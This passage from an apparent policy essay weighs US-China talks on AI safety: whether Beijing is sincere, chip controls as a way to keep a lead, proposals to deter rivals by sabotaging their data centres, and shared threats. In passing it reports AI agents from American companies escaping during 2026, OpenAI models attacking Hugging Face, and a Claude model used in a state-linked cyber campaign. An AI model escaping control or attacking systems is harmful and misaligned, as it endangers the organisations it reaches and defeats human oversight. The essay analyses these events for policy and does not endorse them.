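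McGuire considers an effective agreement to constrain both countries' AI unattainable for now, and can imagine one only after the United States has greatly extended its lead. Until then, McGuire supports narrow safety talks that build relationships. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, present constraints as a goal of the dialogue McGuire wants.

### Whether Beijing means it

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, doubts that Beijing's talk of AI safety is sincere. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* sets out the wider criticism that China has long dissembled in military talks and arms control, and may use AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls. China's conduct in Geneva in 2024 supports this criticism.

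R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* concludes that Washington should hold talks but sign no agreement. Its main objection is that a treaty would bind only the side that honours it. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly expanded its own programme. Inspectors could measure a warship's tonnage under the 1922 naval treaty, but AI has no equivalent measure. This is a strong argument against unverified limits on capability, but not against a common definition of an incident, where it is weak.

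There is also evidence of real Chinese concern. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that warns of human extinction from AI, collects statements by Chinese experts about that danger and describes new Chinese safety bodies. Singer points to Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his own company's. But researchers may be sincerely worried while their government mainly wants chips.

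According to Sheehan, experts in a detailed conversation can usually tell whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and built safeguards against it, because officials who are only pretending to take the danger seriously will struggle with technical questions. This test is more useful than asking whether officials are honest. It shows how well they understand the problem, not what they intend to do, but Washington would learn less by staying out of the talks.

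### Staying ahead as the main safeguard

In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be AI discussions with China if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world", Lawder reported. A country that is ahead has room to delay a risky model, and its rival has a reason to listen.

In the most developed version of this idea, McGuire estimates that tighter chip controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, since Chinese firms will make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. McGuire argues that if Beijing then felt vulnerable to American AI, it would welcome even modest limits on it and would fear getting caught if it cheated.

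The plan depends on what both governments would do once the gap widened. Washington would need an agreement less, and would have to accept limits on itself just when racing ahead looked most rewarding. Beijing might seek relief by other means, such as restricting mineral exports again. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes the paradox that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become.

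Controls may also be unable to produce such a lead. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wire China that he supported them in January 2023 because they might keep China from frontier AI and create a big American lead. He has since argued that they failed. McGuire replies that the problem is loopholes, which Washington can close. The November 2026 rule will test this claim, but its effect on Chinese models may take a year or more to appear.

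Even a long American lead would not protect either country from an American AI agent that escaped. If Bessent is right that Washington would not hold talks if it were behind, cooperation that depends on an American lead would end just when China caught up.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another safeguard, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff. If one country tries to gain overwhelming superiority in AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then covertly spoil a training run, attack the power supply or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. The expectation of sabotage deters countries from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already exists, and want to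 make it more stable with a clear ladder of responses and with data centres far from cities.

The proposal is attractive because it requires no trust. It also addresses a government's worst fear, that a rival might win everything before anyone could respond.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, are among its critics. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage would have to come first, based on a guess about how far a secret project had got. If a government rates the harm it would suffer from its rival's domination at 100, and from carrying out an attack that stopped the project at 20, it does better to attack whenever it puts the rival's chance of success above 20 percent. If the harm from quiet tampering is only 5, the threshold falls to 5 percent. At thresholds that low, governments would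 attack many projects that were never going to succeed.

A country whose data centre was sabotaged would then hide its next one or retaliate. Supporters of sabotage can cite Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges by 2010 without starting a war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, and its enrichment programme recovered. A campaign of sabotage would also make accidents more dangerous, because Chinese engineers who found an escaped American AI agent in a data centre would have good reason to think it was the first stage of an attack.

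### Whether shared threats are enough

The best argument for premise 4 is that some dangers threaten both countries whatever they think of each other, so the reason to cooperate should remain even after a bad summit. Shortly before the September talks, Bessent said Washington was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Teng, a Chinese expert quoted by China Daily (2026), called cooperation against such risks "responsible self-protection" and compared it with US-Soviet work on nuclear dangers.

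Several events of 2026 support the argument. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them. The chair's statement at a Shanghai AI conference in July called for cooperation against the use of AI by terrorists and criminal networks, which is close to Bessent's aim. The governments also agreed on the incident channel less than three weeks after American agencies accused Chinese firms of distillation.

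Cyberattacks also show the limits of a shared interest, because both governments carry them out. After the Beijing summit, Trump said he had raised cybersecurity with Xi and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about thirty organisations. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that China's record of espionage and of placing cyberweapons in advance sets a high bar for trust on AI safety, though Chinese officials can say much the same about the NSA.

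A government can also lose by sharing what it knows about a danger that both countries face. Suppose a warning would prevent 4 units of damage in each country. The sender would keep quiet if the warning revealed a software flaw worth 5 units to its own spies, but would gain by sending it if it revealed only how a laboratory screens requests about pathogens, worth perhaps 1 unit. Cooperation against AI-assisted crime is therefore likely to be uneven, with governments sharing the names of fraudsters more readily than the software flaws those fraudsters use.

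Disagreement over who is to blame can divide the two governments further. Bessent has complained of attackers using Chinese models, while Chinese officials can point out that the agents that escaped in the summer came mostly from American companies. Each government can accept that the threat is real and still conclude that the other should be responsible for fixing it.

Biological terrorism remains the strongest common interest, but the two countries have not yet had to face it together. If McGuire is right about what changed minds in 1962, the two governments may agree on little of substance until they have narrowly avoided a disaster.
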